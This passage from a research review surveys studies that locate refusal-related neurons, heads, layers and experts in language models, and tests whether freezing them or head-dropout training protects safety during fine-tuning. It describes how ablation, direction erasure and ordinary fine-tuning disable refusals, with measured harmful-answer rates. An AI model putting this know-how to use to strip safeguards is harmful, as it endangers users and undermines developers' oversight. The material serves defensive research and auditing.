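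The original code for recognising refusals was not available, so Li and colleagues tried phrase matching and a GPT-4 judge. The judge agreed closely with a human rater (kappa of at least 0.88 in every model), but neither method reproduced the published results. The boundary also depended on the questions. When they replaced the original 731 questions with two new sets, Llama 2 showed several peaks instead of one, and the Phi-3 model showed no clear boundary. The depth at which a model begins to separate harmful from harmless requests seems fairly stable, but the second stage did not produce a definite list of layers from it.

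### Different kinds of harm

Nine of the ten mixed datasets came from one collection and were almost identical in average meaning. The original dataset was slightly different, which affected the overlap. Li and colleagues measured the overlap with SafeNeuron in a Llama 3 model after deleting the neurons for ordinary tasks. It fell by 23.7% when they added the original dataset last, but by only 3.3% when they started with the original and added one of the nine similar datasets last.

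Both orders end at the same overlap of 0.19. If the 23.7% fall is relative, like the other percentage falls in the paper, the nine similar datasets alone overlapped by only about 0.25. Differences in meaning therefore cannot explain most of the disagreement in this case, much of which arose between random samples of the same collection.

To test the effect of meaning more directly, the researchers built datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs, violence or cybercrime. They used five categories for SNIP and Wanda and twelve for SafeNeuron, then checked whether datasets closer in meaning gave sets that overlapped more.

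| Method | Correlation between similarity in meaning and overlap |
|---|---|
| SNIP and Wanda | 0.51–0.77 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.12–0.28 |

SNIP and Wanda seem to depend more on the prompts' subject than SafeNeuron does. The estimates are rough because five categories form only ten pairs and each category appears in four of them. In the smaller Llama 2 model, none of SNIP's correlations was statistically significant.

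### Three possible explanations

Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the missing fixed region. Safety may depend on components that are spread through the model and vary with the input. The region may exist but have no sharp edge. Or other neurons may take over when someone freezes or disables the ones a search has found.

The study provides some evidence about the first explanation, that different inputs use different components. If so, datasets with different meanings should give different sets, as they did for SNIP and Wanda. But the same correlation would appear if these methods selected weights that process the topic of a request and play no part in refusing it.

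The second explanation predicts that the searches differ mainly in components near the cut-off. The rise in overlap at looser cut-offs is compatible with this, though larger sets also overlap more by chance. Comparing the scores behind each set would be a better test. If the components that appear in only some sets all score just above or below the cut-off, the sets lack a sharp boundary. If some rank near the top with one dataset and near the bottom with another, the datasets point to different components.

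The study cannot test compensation, because it compares lists of components and does not measure how disabling them changes the model's behavior. Compensation alone would not explain the low overlap either. None of these methods searches for a minimal set, so both members of a backup pair could appear on every list.

Testing whether backup explains the disagreement between datasets would require repeated ablation on several datasets. In their study of models that accept images, Li, Zhang and colleagues switched off the neurons they had already found and searched again. They accepted a neuron only if ablating it lowered the probability of refusal by more than chance would explain, based on a comparison with 300 control neurons from outside the candidate list. Researchers could run this loop separately on each of ten datasets. If the first round finds different members of the same backup groups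 on different datasets, the complete sets should overlap more than the first-round sets do. If they don't, backup is not the main reason for the disagreement.

### A more consistent result for safety neurons

An earlier study, *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), reported much greater stability. It ran each model on the same text before and after safety training and scored each neuron by the typical difference between its two activations. It labelled the 20,000 neurons with the largest differences, between 3% and 6% of each model's total, as safety neurons.

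To test the safety neurons, the researchers generated answers with the earlier version while copying in these neurons' activations from the safety-trained version at every token. A separate model scored the safety of the answers. Copying the activations of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The table uses the published scores to show how much of the improvement from safety training was reproduced by copying the safety neurons' activations.

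| Model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma-7B | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |

The researchers had chosen the neurons using a fifth dataset, which means the set's effect carried over well to new harmful prompts. When they repeated the training with five random seeds, the resulting sets of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%, and the neurons' rankings were almost the same.

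This is compatible with the results from the ten datasets, because Chen and colleagues changed the training seed and kept the search prompts comparable, while Li and colleagues changed the prompts and kept the model. Chen and colleagues' training method also favoured stability. It learned only one multiplier for each neuron's activation and left the original weights unchanged, so all five runs adjusted the same neurons in the same base model. They say they do not know how training all the weights would affect the result.

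The two studies also measured different kinds of consistency. A set can work on new prompts even if a search on those prompts would return a different set. This is especially likely for a set of 20,000 neurons, which can include many with similar functions. To compare the studies directly, researchers would have to test each of the ten sets from one method on the other nine datasets.

The studies do agree that safety components are rarely only for safety. When Chen and colleagues trained the same models to be more helpful, about 15,000 of the most affected neurons were the same as after safety training, but their activations differed. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the helpful version into the safe one made all three models more helpful and less safe, and copying in the opposite direction did the reverse. Searches could therefore return identical lists of neurons for two models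 that behave quite differently.

### Which models have matching components?

Each neuron and attention head has a number that gives its position in the model. Whether the same number refers to the same component in two models depends on how the models are related.

| Models compared | Do the numbers correspond? |
|---|---|
| Same base model, different fine-tuning | Yes, though fine-tuning may change what a component does |
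| Same design, pretraining from a new seed | The numbers exist in both models, but their meaning is arbitrary |
| Same family, different sizes | No |
| Different families | No |

A new pretraining seed makes the neuron numbers arbitrary. Swapping neurons 5 and 9 of an MLP block, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the model's answers, because the block adds up the neurons' outputs. But a set that contained neuron 5 and not neuron 9 would now contain the wrong neuron. Nothing makes training from a new random start put a function in the same place as last time, so two models with identical mechanisms could have safety sets that overlap only by chance. The five training seeds in the safety-neuron study and the probe seeds in *NeST* don't test this, because none of them changed the pretraining.

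Models of different sizes do not have the same numbers of components. In the safety-neuron study, the Llama 2 model has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons each, and the Gemma model has 28 layers of 24,576. Gemma's residual stream also has a quarter fewer dimensions, so researchers cannot directly compare the directions its neurons write with those in Llama.

Fine-tuning from the same base preserves the numbering of heads and neurons, and Zhou and colleagues found considerable overlap between the safety heads of two such chat models. *NeST* used the numbering to locate the safety neurons of ten chat models in ten versions that had been trained further for medicine, programming and other uses. Retraining only those neurons on safety data lowered the average harmful-answer rate on adversarial prompts from 53.8% to 0.8%. The original neurons were therefore still useful for adding safe behaviour, though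 the further-trained models' existing safe behaviour may not have depended on them. Retraining an equal number of random neurons would show how much the choice of neurons mattered.

### Circuits during training and across sizes

Roles in a circuit can be more stable than the components that fill them. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the circuits for four simple language tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using many checkpoints from each model's training on 300 billion tokens.

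In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model could still perform the name task. To check whether it still used the same procedure, the researchers ablated the connections from one type of head to the next, then divided the effect by the effect of ablating everything that could influence the receiving heads. This ratio was generally above 50% for each step of the procedure, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. It did not shift sharply after the circuit formed, even when individual heads changed roles.

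Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may have kept performance steady, but they did not test this. Ordinary learning could also explain it, because another head could have learned the same role over billions of training tokens.

The same types of head appeared in the larger models, with some exceptions, such as the 160-million-parameter model's lack of one type that the others used to detect repeated names. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. A head in a small model may therefore correspond to several heads in a large one, or to none.

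A component's effect can even change sign between model families. In GPT-2 small, copy-suppressing heads work against the right answer on the name task. In the Pythia models, Tigges and colleagues found that heads of the same type help, because both names are already strong predictions when the heads act, and the heads suppress the name that appears more often. Researchers who matched heads only by their effect on the score would miss that these heads do the same thing.

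This evidence comes from one family of models on simple tasks, with one training run per model size. The researchers expect that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may show less consistency. Refusal could be such a task, since a model can refuse for many reasons and in many wordings.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models use a mixture of experts, which replaces the usual MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. This adds a new kind of component to the search, and the choice of dataset can strongly affect the search results.

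Some studies describe "safety experts", which the router picks more often for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) finds a few such experts in one model, but most of the apparent concentration disappears when the count includes every expert the router selects. Directions associated with safety experts influenced refusal more than directions associated with random experts did, but only in one of the models tested. How much more often the router picks an expert for harmful prompts is therefore a poor guide to that expert's role in refusal.

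*RARE* (2026) suggests a reason. It gave a model the same harmful request followed by either a refusal or a compliant answer, and the choice of experts changed much less than it did between different requests. It also compared ordinary translation and coding requests with versions designed to make the model refuse. The router chose similar experts for both versions of a task, but clearly different experts for different tasks. A search that compares harmful prompts about weapons with harmless ones about cooking may therefore return experts on weapons. Comparing refused and answered requests on the same subject would reduce this problem.

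Safety-critical weights also seem to lie in different places. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, scored each weight by

|σ × gradient|,

where the gradient measures how steeply a judge's safety rating changes with the weight, and σ is a standard deviation that stands for how much the weight is likely to vary. In ordinary models the highest scores were concentrated in the middle layers, and in mixture-of-experts models they shifted to the experts in later layers. Experts hold most of the weights in such models, so some shift towards them would occur even if safety-critical weights were spread at random. That would not explain the shift to later layers.

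### Reasoning models

In reasoning models, the decision to refuse can form during the reasoning as well as before or after it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, generated five reasoning texts for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each text. In all four models tested, answers to the same prompt varied much less when they followed the same reasoning text, so part of the decision must form during the reasoning.

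Searches that measure only the first token after the prompt, as the refusal gap does in an ordinary chat model, may miss the components that matter during this stage. Erasing a single refusal direction also increased harmful answers in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and it typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30%. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* found that, in several reasoning models, a probe that predicts refusal from the residual stream gives high scores during the reasoning and much lower scores at the fixed tokens that end it. In these models, a set of components found at one position may not carry over even to another position in the same answer.

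### What researchers can compare instead of position

Relative depth and component type are the easiest properties to compare, but they can also differ between model families. Chen and colleagues found that most safety neurons were in the deeper layers in Llama 2 and Mistral, but mainly in the first and last layers in Gemma. Even when two models have similar distributions, this is weak evidence that the neurons have similar functions, because a layer contains thousands of neurons with different roles.

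A neuron's responses to a shared list of prompts are more informative. *NeST* uses these responses to group neurons within one model, and the same approach could match neurons between models. Suppose a neuron in one model has activations of 9, 8, 0 and 1 on four prompts, and a neuron in another has 17, 16, 1 and 2. Their correlation is 0.998, even though their positions and scales differ. Four prompts would be far too few in practice, because some of the hundreds of thousands of neurons will match closely by chance. The prompts also need to vary in more than harmfulness, or all neurons that respond to harm will look alike.

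Two neurons with matching responses can still affect the answer differently. To check, researchers can ablate the matched components in both models and compare the changes in refusal, including how the components interact. If two components compensate for each other in one model, their counterparts should do the same in the other.

Researchers can also compare how models react to the same text without having to match their components, which have no common numbering. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the first sentence of the reasoning could largely determine whether a model refused, even when the alternative sentences meant almost the same thing. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in a second model from a different family. Both models were trained on reasoning from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and this shared training data may explain the similarity.

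## Do these findings help protect a model?

These findings help protect a model, but less than one would expect if safety depended on a fixed set of components. Freezing such a set during fine-tuning preserved some refusals in several experiments but very few in the most demanding one. Training that spreads refusal across attention heads made models far more resistant to adversarial prompts, although the extra safety training may explain part of that gain.

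### Freezing safety components during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a chat model refuse less often, even when the training examples are harmless. If refusal depends on known components, a developer might prevent this by freezing their weights so that fine-tuning doesn't change them. Wei, Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). They estimated how much removing each weight would affect the model's refusals and froze the weights with the largest estimated effect. They then fine-tuned the rest on 10, 50 or 100 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. The table gives the share of 100 harmful prompts that the model answered afterwards.

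| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing made a clear difference only after 10 examples. Even that benefit may have come from how many weights were frozen rather than which ones. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen weights would show how much the choice of weights mattered.

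Li and Kim (2024) report a better result in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. They scored whole neurons and channels once on harmful prompts and once on ordinary tasks. About 1.3% of these units in Llama-2-7B-chat seemed to matter only for safety, and about 71% mattered for both. They froze the safety-only units and the most important shared ones, about 7.5% of the total. In a second version, they froze all the shared units as well.

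Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, looked for safety neurons that the model did not also need for ordinary text. They strengthened only those neurons, by training them on 50 examples of refusals, and did not freeze anything. They then fine-tuned the model on school mathematics problems.

All three studies tested Llama-2-7B-chat on prompts from AdvBench and counted refusals by phrase matching, so their results are comparable.

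| Study | Protection | Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 67% of weights frozen | 100 Alpaca instructions | 94% | 89% |
| Li and Kim | About 7.5% of units frozen | Alpaca instructions | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Li and Kim | About 72% of units frozen | Alpaca instructions | 5.3% | 2.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Selected neurons strengthened first | Mathematics problems | 41% | 26% |

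The two studies differ most in the column without protection. Wei and colleagues used the same model and the same collection of instructions as Li and Kim, yet fine-tuning did far more damage in Wei and colleagues' study. Other training settings, such as the size of the updates, probably explain this. The studies therefore don't contradict each other, because freezing may slow a mild loss of refusals and still fail against a severe one.

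Li and Kim's other tests support the same conclusion. When they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on another set of ordinary instructions, the harmful-answer rate on a harder set of prompts rose from 6% to 60%. Freezing the smaller set of units limited the rate to 52%, and freezing the larger set limited it to 42%. Li and Kim write in their summary that freezing lets a model retain its safety, which overstates these results.

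Li and Kim tested whether protected models keep their refusals only because freezing units slows learning. When they doubled the number of training passes, the protected models reached the same training loss as the others or a lower one, which rules out that explanation. They also tried three methods that train only a small number of parameters, and models trained this way lost more safety than models given ordinary fine-tuning. But these methods add new parameters that can influence the whole model, so they can't replace a test that freezes randomly chosen units.

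Zhao and colleagues found that protection depended on which neurons they strengthened. Their Mistral model answered 36% of the harmful prompts before any training and 79% after fine-tuning on mathematics. When they strengthened all its safety neurons before fine-tuning, it answered 72%. When they strengthened only the safety neurons not needed for ordinary text, it answered 41%. Accuracy on mathematics was almost the same with and without this protection. The researchers attribute the remaining harmful answers to a shortage of safety neurons that are not also needed for ordinary text.

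Developers can also freeze whole layers. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports that freezing a few consecutive middle layers largely preserved safety. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the search for the exact boundaries of these layers, but freezing them might help even if the boundaries are arbitrary. Freezing equally long runs of layers elsewhere in the model would test this. On a finer scale, Yu and colleagues kept 96.5% of a model's safety by not updating their safety circuit while fine-tuning the model for helpfulness.

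### How fine-tuning can bypass frozen components

Freezing a component preserves its weights, but its input and the way later components use its output can still change. Suppose a frozen component adds 5s to the refusal gap, where s is the strength of a harm signal from earlier layers. Other components add o, and with a constant offset of −2, the gap is 5s − 2 + o.

| What fine-tuning changes | s | o | Refusal gap | Refuses? |
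|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Earlier layers weaken the signal | 0.3 | 0 | −0.5 | No |
| Other components oppose refusal | 1 | −4 | −1 | No |

The frozen component is identical in all three rows. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways of this kind around the original safety mechanism. They did not trace one, but with 67% of its weights frozen, their 7-billion-parameter model still had more than two billion that could change. Many different combinations of those weights could lower the refusal gap, so blocking some combinations leaves others available.

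A search by ablation may also return the wrong set to freeze. In the earlier example with sufficient sets AB, AD and CD, the detectors A and C form a breaking set. If a developer freezes A and C, fine-tuning can still disable B and D, which turn a detection into a refusal. Freezing A and B would keep a sufficient set intact, and refusal would survive unless something weakened that set's input or opposed its output. Wei and colleagues and Li and Kim both checked their sets by removing them, which identifies breaking sets. The result also depends on the search prompts, so a set found with one dataset may omit components that another dataset would have identified.

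Monitoring requires less of the set of safety neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) uses the activations of safety neurons to build a safeguard for a model. These neurons only have to carry information about harm, even if other neurons carry the same information. A developer would still need to retest the monitor after fine-tuning, because the activations may have changed.

### Training that spreads refusal across attention heads

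Instead of protecting a small set of components, developers can try to make the model depend less on any small set. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* does this by switching off random heads during safety training.

The researchers recorded how each of four chat models responded to 256 harmful instructions and to ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They then trained each model to reproduce its own responses. On the harmful instructions, they switched off each attention head with a probability of one half and doubled the output of the remaining heads, which kept the average total output the same. On the ordinary instructions, all heads stayed on. The harmful instructions had a weight of 0.2 in the training objective and the ordinary ones 0.8. After training, each model used all its heads normally.

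To see why this should spread refusal, suppose that n heads add equal shares of a total contribution C to the refusal gap. Each share is C/n, and during training it is either 0 or 2C/n with equal probability. The total still averages C, but its standard deviation is

C / √n.

The contribution is therefore missing half the time if one head supplies all of it. Spreading the contribution across 16 heads reduces its standard deviation to a quarter of C, so the model can refuse much more reliably during training.

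The researchers tested the models with four kinds of adversarial prompt. They also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks and how often the models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, trained | Largest fall on a benchmark | Harmless requests refused, original and trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 38–100% | 0–0.7% | 2.5 points | 79% and 81% |
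| Llama 3 | 74–100% | 0–1.3% | 1.2 points | 63% and 60% |
| Qwen | 81–100% | 0–2% | 1.2 points | 54% and 54% |
| Qwen 2 | 75–100% | 0.7–21% | 1.0 point | 15% and 13% |

The improvement is large, and the model loses little usefulness. The researchers could not tell whether dropout or the limited set of ordinary instructions caused the slight falls in accuracy. They add that lower dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.3 could reduce usefulness noticeably.

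The table compares the trained models with the originals, which had not received the additional safety training. Training on the same examples without dropout might produce some of the same resistance. We need to compare against models trained that way before we can credit the whole improvement to spreading refusal over more heads.

### Does head dropout create real redundancy?

The researchers also ablated attention heads before and after training. For each harmful prompt, they ranked the heads by the size of their contribution along the refusal direction, whether positive or negative, and removed the highest-ranked ones. As more heads were removed, harmful answers increased much more slowly in the trained models.

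This result would follow if more heads now contribute to refusal, or if inactive backup heads take over when the active ones are removed. But it would also follow if training had moved refusal to a different direction, or into the MLP neurons, which dropout never switched off. The ranking would then select the wrong heads, and the model could still depend on a few components the test did not remove.

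A greedy search that rescored the heads after each removal would be a stronger test, because it could detect backups as they became active. The search should also include neurons and use a refusal direction recomputed from the trained model. If refusals survived this search too, the case for real redundancy would be much stronger.

Even then, the heads need not be backups in the strict sense. If ten heads each add 1 to the refusal gap and everything else contributes −4, the model refuses until six heads are removed, even though no head takes over for another.

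The related method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* passed a somewhat more independent test. Its training erased refusal directions, while the test removed safety neurons, so the model's greater robustness is less likely to come from adapting to one way of finding safety components. Still, the evidence for each method comes from the paper that introduced it.

Refusal can also be concentrated in a few token positions. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More than Just a Few Tokens Deep* argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which leaves the model vulnerable if an attacker gets it past them. Teaching a model to refuse later in an answer gives it another chance to stop, but doesn't necessarily involve more components. Varying the opening words of the refusals used in training could complement this, since Labunets found that this variation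 spread the resulting activation changes over more directions.

### Can safety be separated from other abilities?

Freezing safety components makes the most sense if they do little else, because a developer could then protect them without limiting what the model learns. Researchers disagree about whether this is possible, partly because they test different kinds of separation between safety and other functions.

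Li and Kim argue that a model already has the knowledge it needs for harmful answers before safety training, so the training only has to teach it when to refuse a request and how to word the refusal. They call this the superficial safety alignment hypothesis and infer that a small number of components should be enough for safety. When they removed the safety-only units from Llama-2-7B-chat, its harmful-answer rate rose from 18% to 84%, while its average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%.

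This experiment shows that removing a few units can break refusal, but it doesn't show that those units are enough to produce it. The effect depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's request. With one, removing the same units raised the rate only from 3% to 19%, so the instructions seem to make up for much of the loss.

Li and Kim call another 15% of the units redundant because removing them had little effect on safety or usefulness. These units may do nothing, but some could be backups that become active only when the safety-only units are gone. Removing both groups together would distinguish the two cases.

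Wei and colleagues also found evidence that the weights behind refusals are partly separate from those behind ordinary abilities. Removing the weights that scored highest on refusals destroyed the model's ordinary abilities too. But when they excluded weights that were also important for ordinary tasks, removing less than 3% of the model ended most refusals, while average accuracy stayed above 50%, down from 58%. However, guessing would score about 37.5% on these six tasks, because half have two options and half have four. A model at 50% would have lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing.

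In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for separation in the directions along which training changes the weights. For each of five Llama and Qwen models, they computed the difference between the weights before and after alignment training and found its main directions. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of the weight change that lay along those directions.

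The directions increased both mathematical ability and harmfulness more than random directions did. If they were specific to safety, they should have mattered mostly for the harmful fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers and removed the part of the resulting change along these directions, both effects shrank together. Any training seems to have a strong effect along these directions.

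They also compared the main subspaces of different weight changes. For two subspaces of k dimensions, with perpendicular unit vectors as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, their measure is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / k,

the sum of the squared dot products between the two sets of vectors, divided by k. It is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. The changes from harmful and from useful fine-tuning overlapped more with each other than either did with the change from alignment training. One possible reason is that both started from the same aligned model. The researchers found similar overlap in activations. Two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with mathematics prompts.

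These results are evidence against a large subspace reserved for safety, but they don't rule out a small one. Suppose two subspaces of 100 dimensions share 99 perpendicular directions and differ only in the last. Their overlap is 0.99, yet the remaining direction could control refusal. The findings are therefore compatible with the experiments in which erasing one direction suppressed refusals.

The two sides also agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Li and Kim found far more units that served both safety and ordinary tasks than units that served only safety. A few components can be necessary for refusal even though most of the computation behind it is shared with ordinary tasks. If only those few are frozen, further training can still change the shared computation, but freezing that as well limits what the model can learn.

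A defence may still work without complete separation. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues observe that weight changes perpendicular to the alignment direction quickly damage safety, and they use the alignment direction to anchor fine-tuning. This limit could help simply by keeping the model close to its original state. Given the results from Ponkshe and colleagues, it is worth checking how much useful learning the limit prevents.

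### What can an auditor conclude from an ablation?

If a model still refuses after an auditor removes a set of components, the auditor can conclude only that the set was not necessary for refusal under those conditions. The components may be irrelevant, or a backup may have replaced them. Removing them may also have lowered the refusal gap without taking it below zero, or the set may have contained components that support refusal and others that oppose it, so that the effects of removing them cancelled out.

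Removing the remaining suspected components on their own helps to narrow this down. Zhao and colleagues removed safety neurons layer by layer. When they started from the last layer, they had to remove nearly all of them before refusals collapsed. When they started from the first layer, refusals collapsed after only 10 layers in Llama-2-7B-chat. The neurons in later layers were still present, so they could not sustain refusal by themselves. If removing either group alone had not ended refusal but removing both had, the auditor would have reason to suspect backup and could check the refusal gap for a threshold effect.

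Testing every pair of components on a short list supports a limited claim about redundancy. If ablating any of the 1,225 pairs from a list of 50 components doesn't end refusal, the model still refuses after losing any two of them. It might not if it loses three, or one that isn't on the list.

If ablating a set of components ends refusal, removing that set was enough for the prompts, replacement value and measure of refusal used in the test. Other sets may work equally well, and some components in this one may be unnecessary. The result doesn't show that the set produces refusal by itself or that freezing it would protect the model. A report should include controls for the most likely alternative explanations.

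| Control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Remove random sets of the same size and type from the same layers | Whether any damage of this extent would end refusal |
| Test ordinary tasks and the coherence of the answers | Whether the model still works |
| Use a judge as well as phrase matching, and read a sample | Whether the model gives harmful help or only changes its wording |
| Repeat with another replacement value | Whether the result depends on the ablation method |
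| Restore members singly and in small groups | Whether the set contains unnecessary components |
| Search again with the set removed, and with new prompts and seeds | Whether there are backups or alternative sets |
| Test new kinds of harm, other languages and other system prompts | How widely the result applies |

A random control can be very informative. When Zhao and colleagues removed the safety neurons they had identified in Llama-2-7B-chat, the average harmful-answer rate rose from 4% to 87%. Removing the same number of random neurons raised it only to 6%. Testing other languages also matters, because the safety neurons they found for any two of five languages usually overlapped by less than 30%.

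The report should also give the number of prompts and the uncertainty. If a model gives no harmful answers to 50 randomly chosen prompts after an ablation, its true rate of harmful answers on similar prompts could still be almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level. With 500 prompts, the limit would be about 0.6%. Neither figure covers adversarial prompts designed after the audit.
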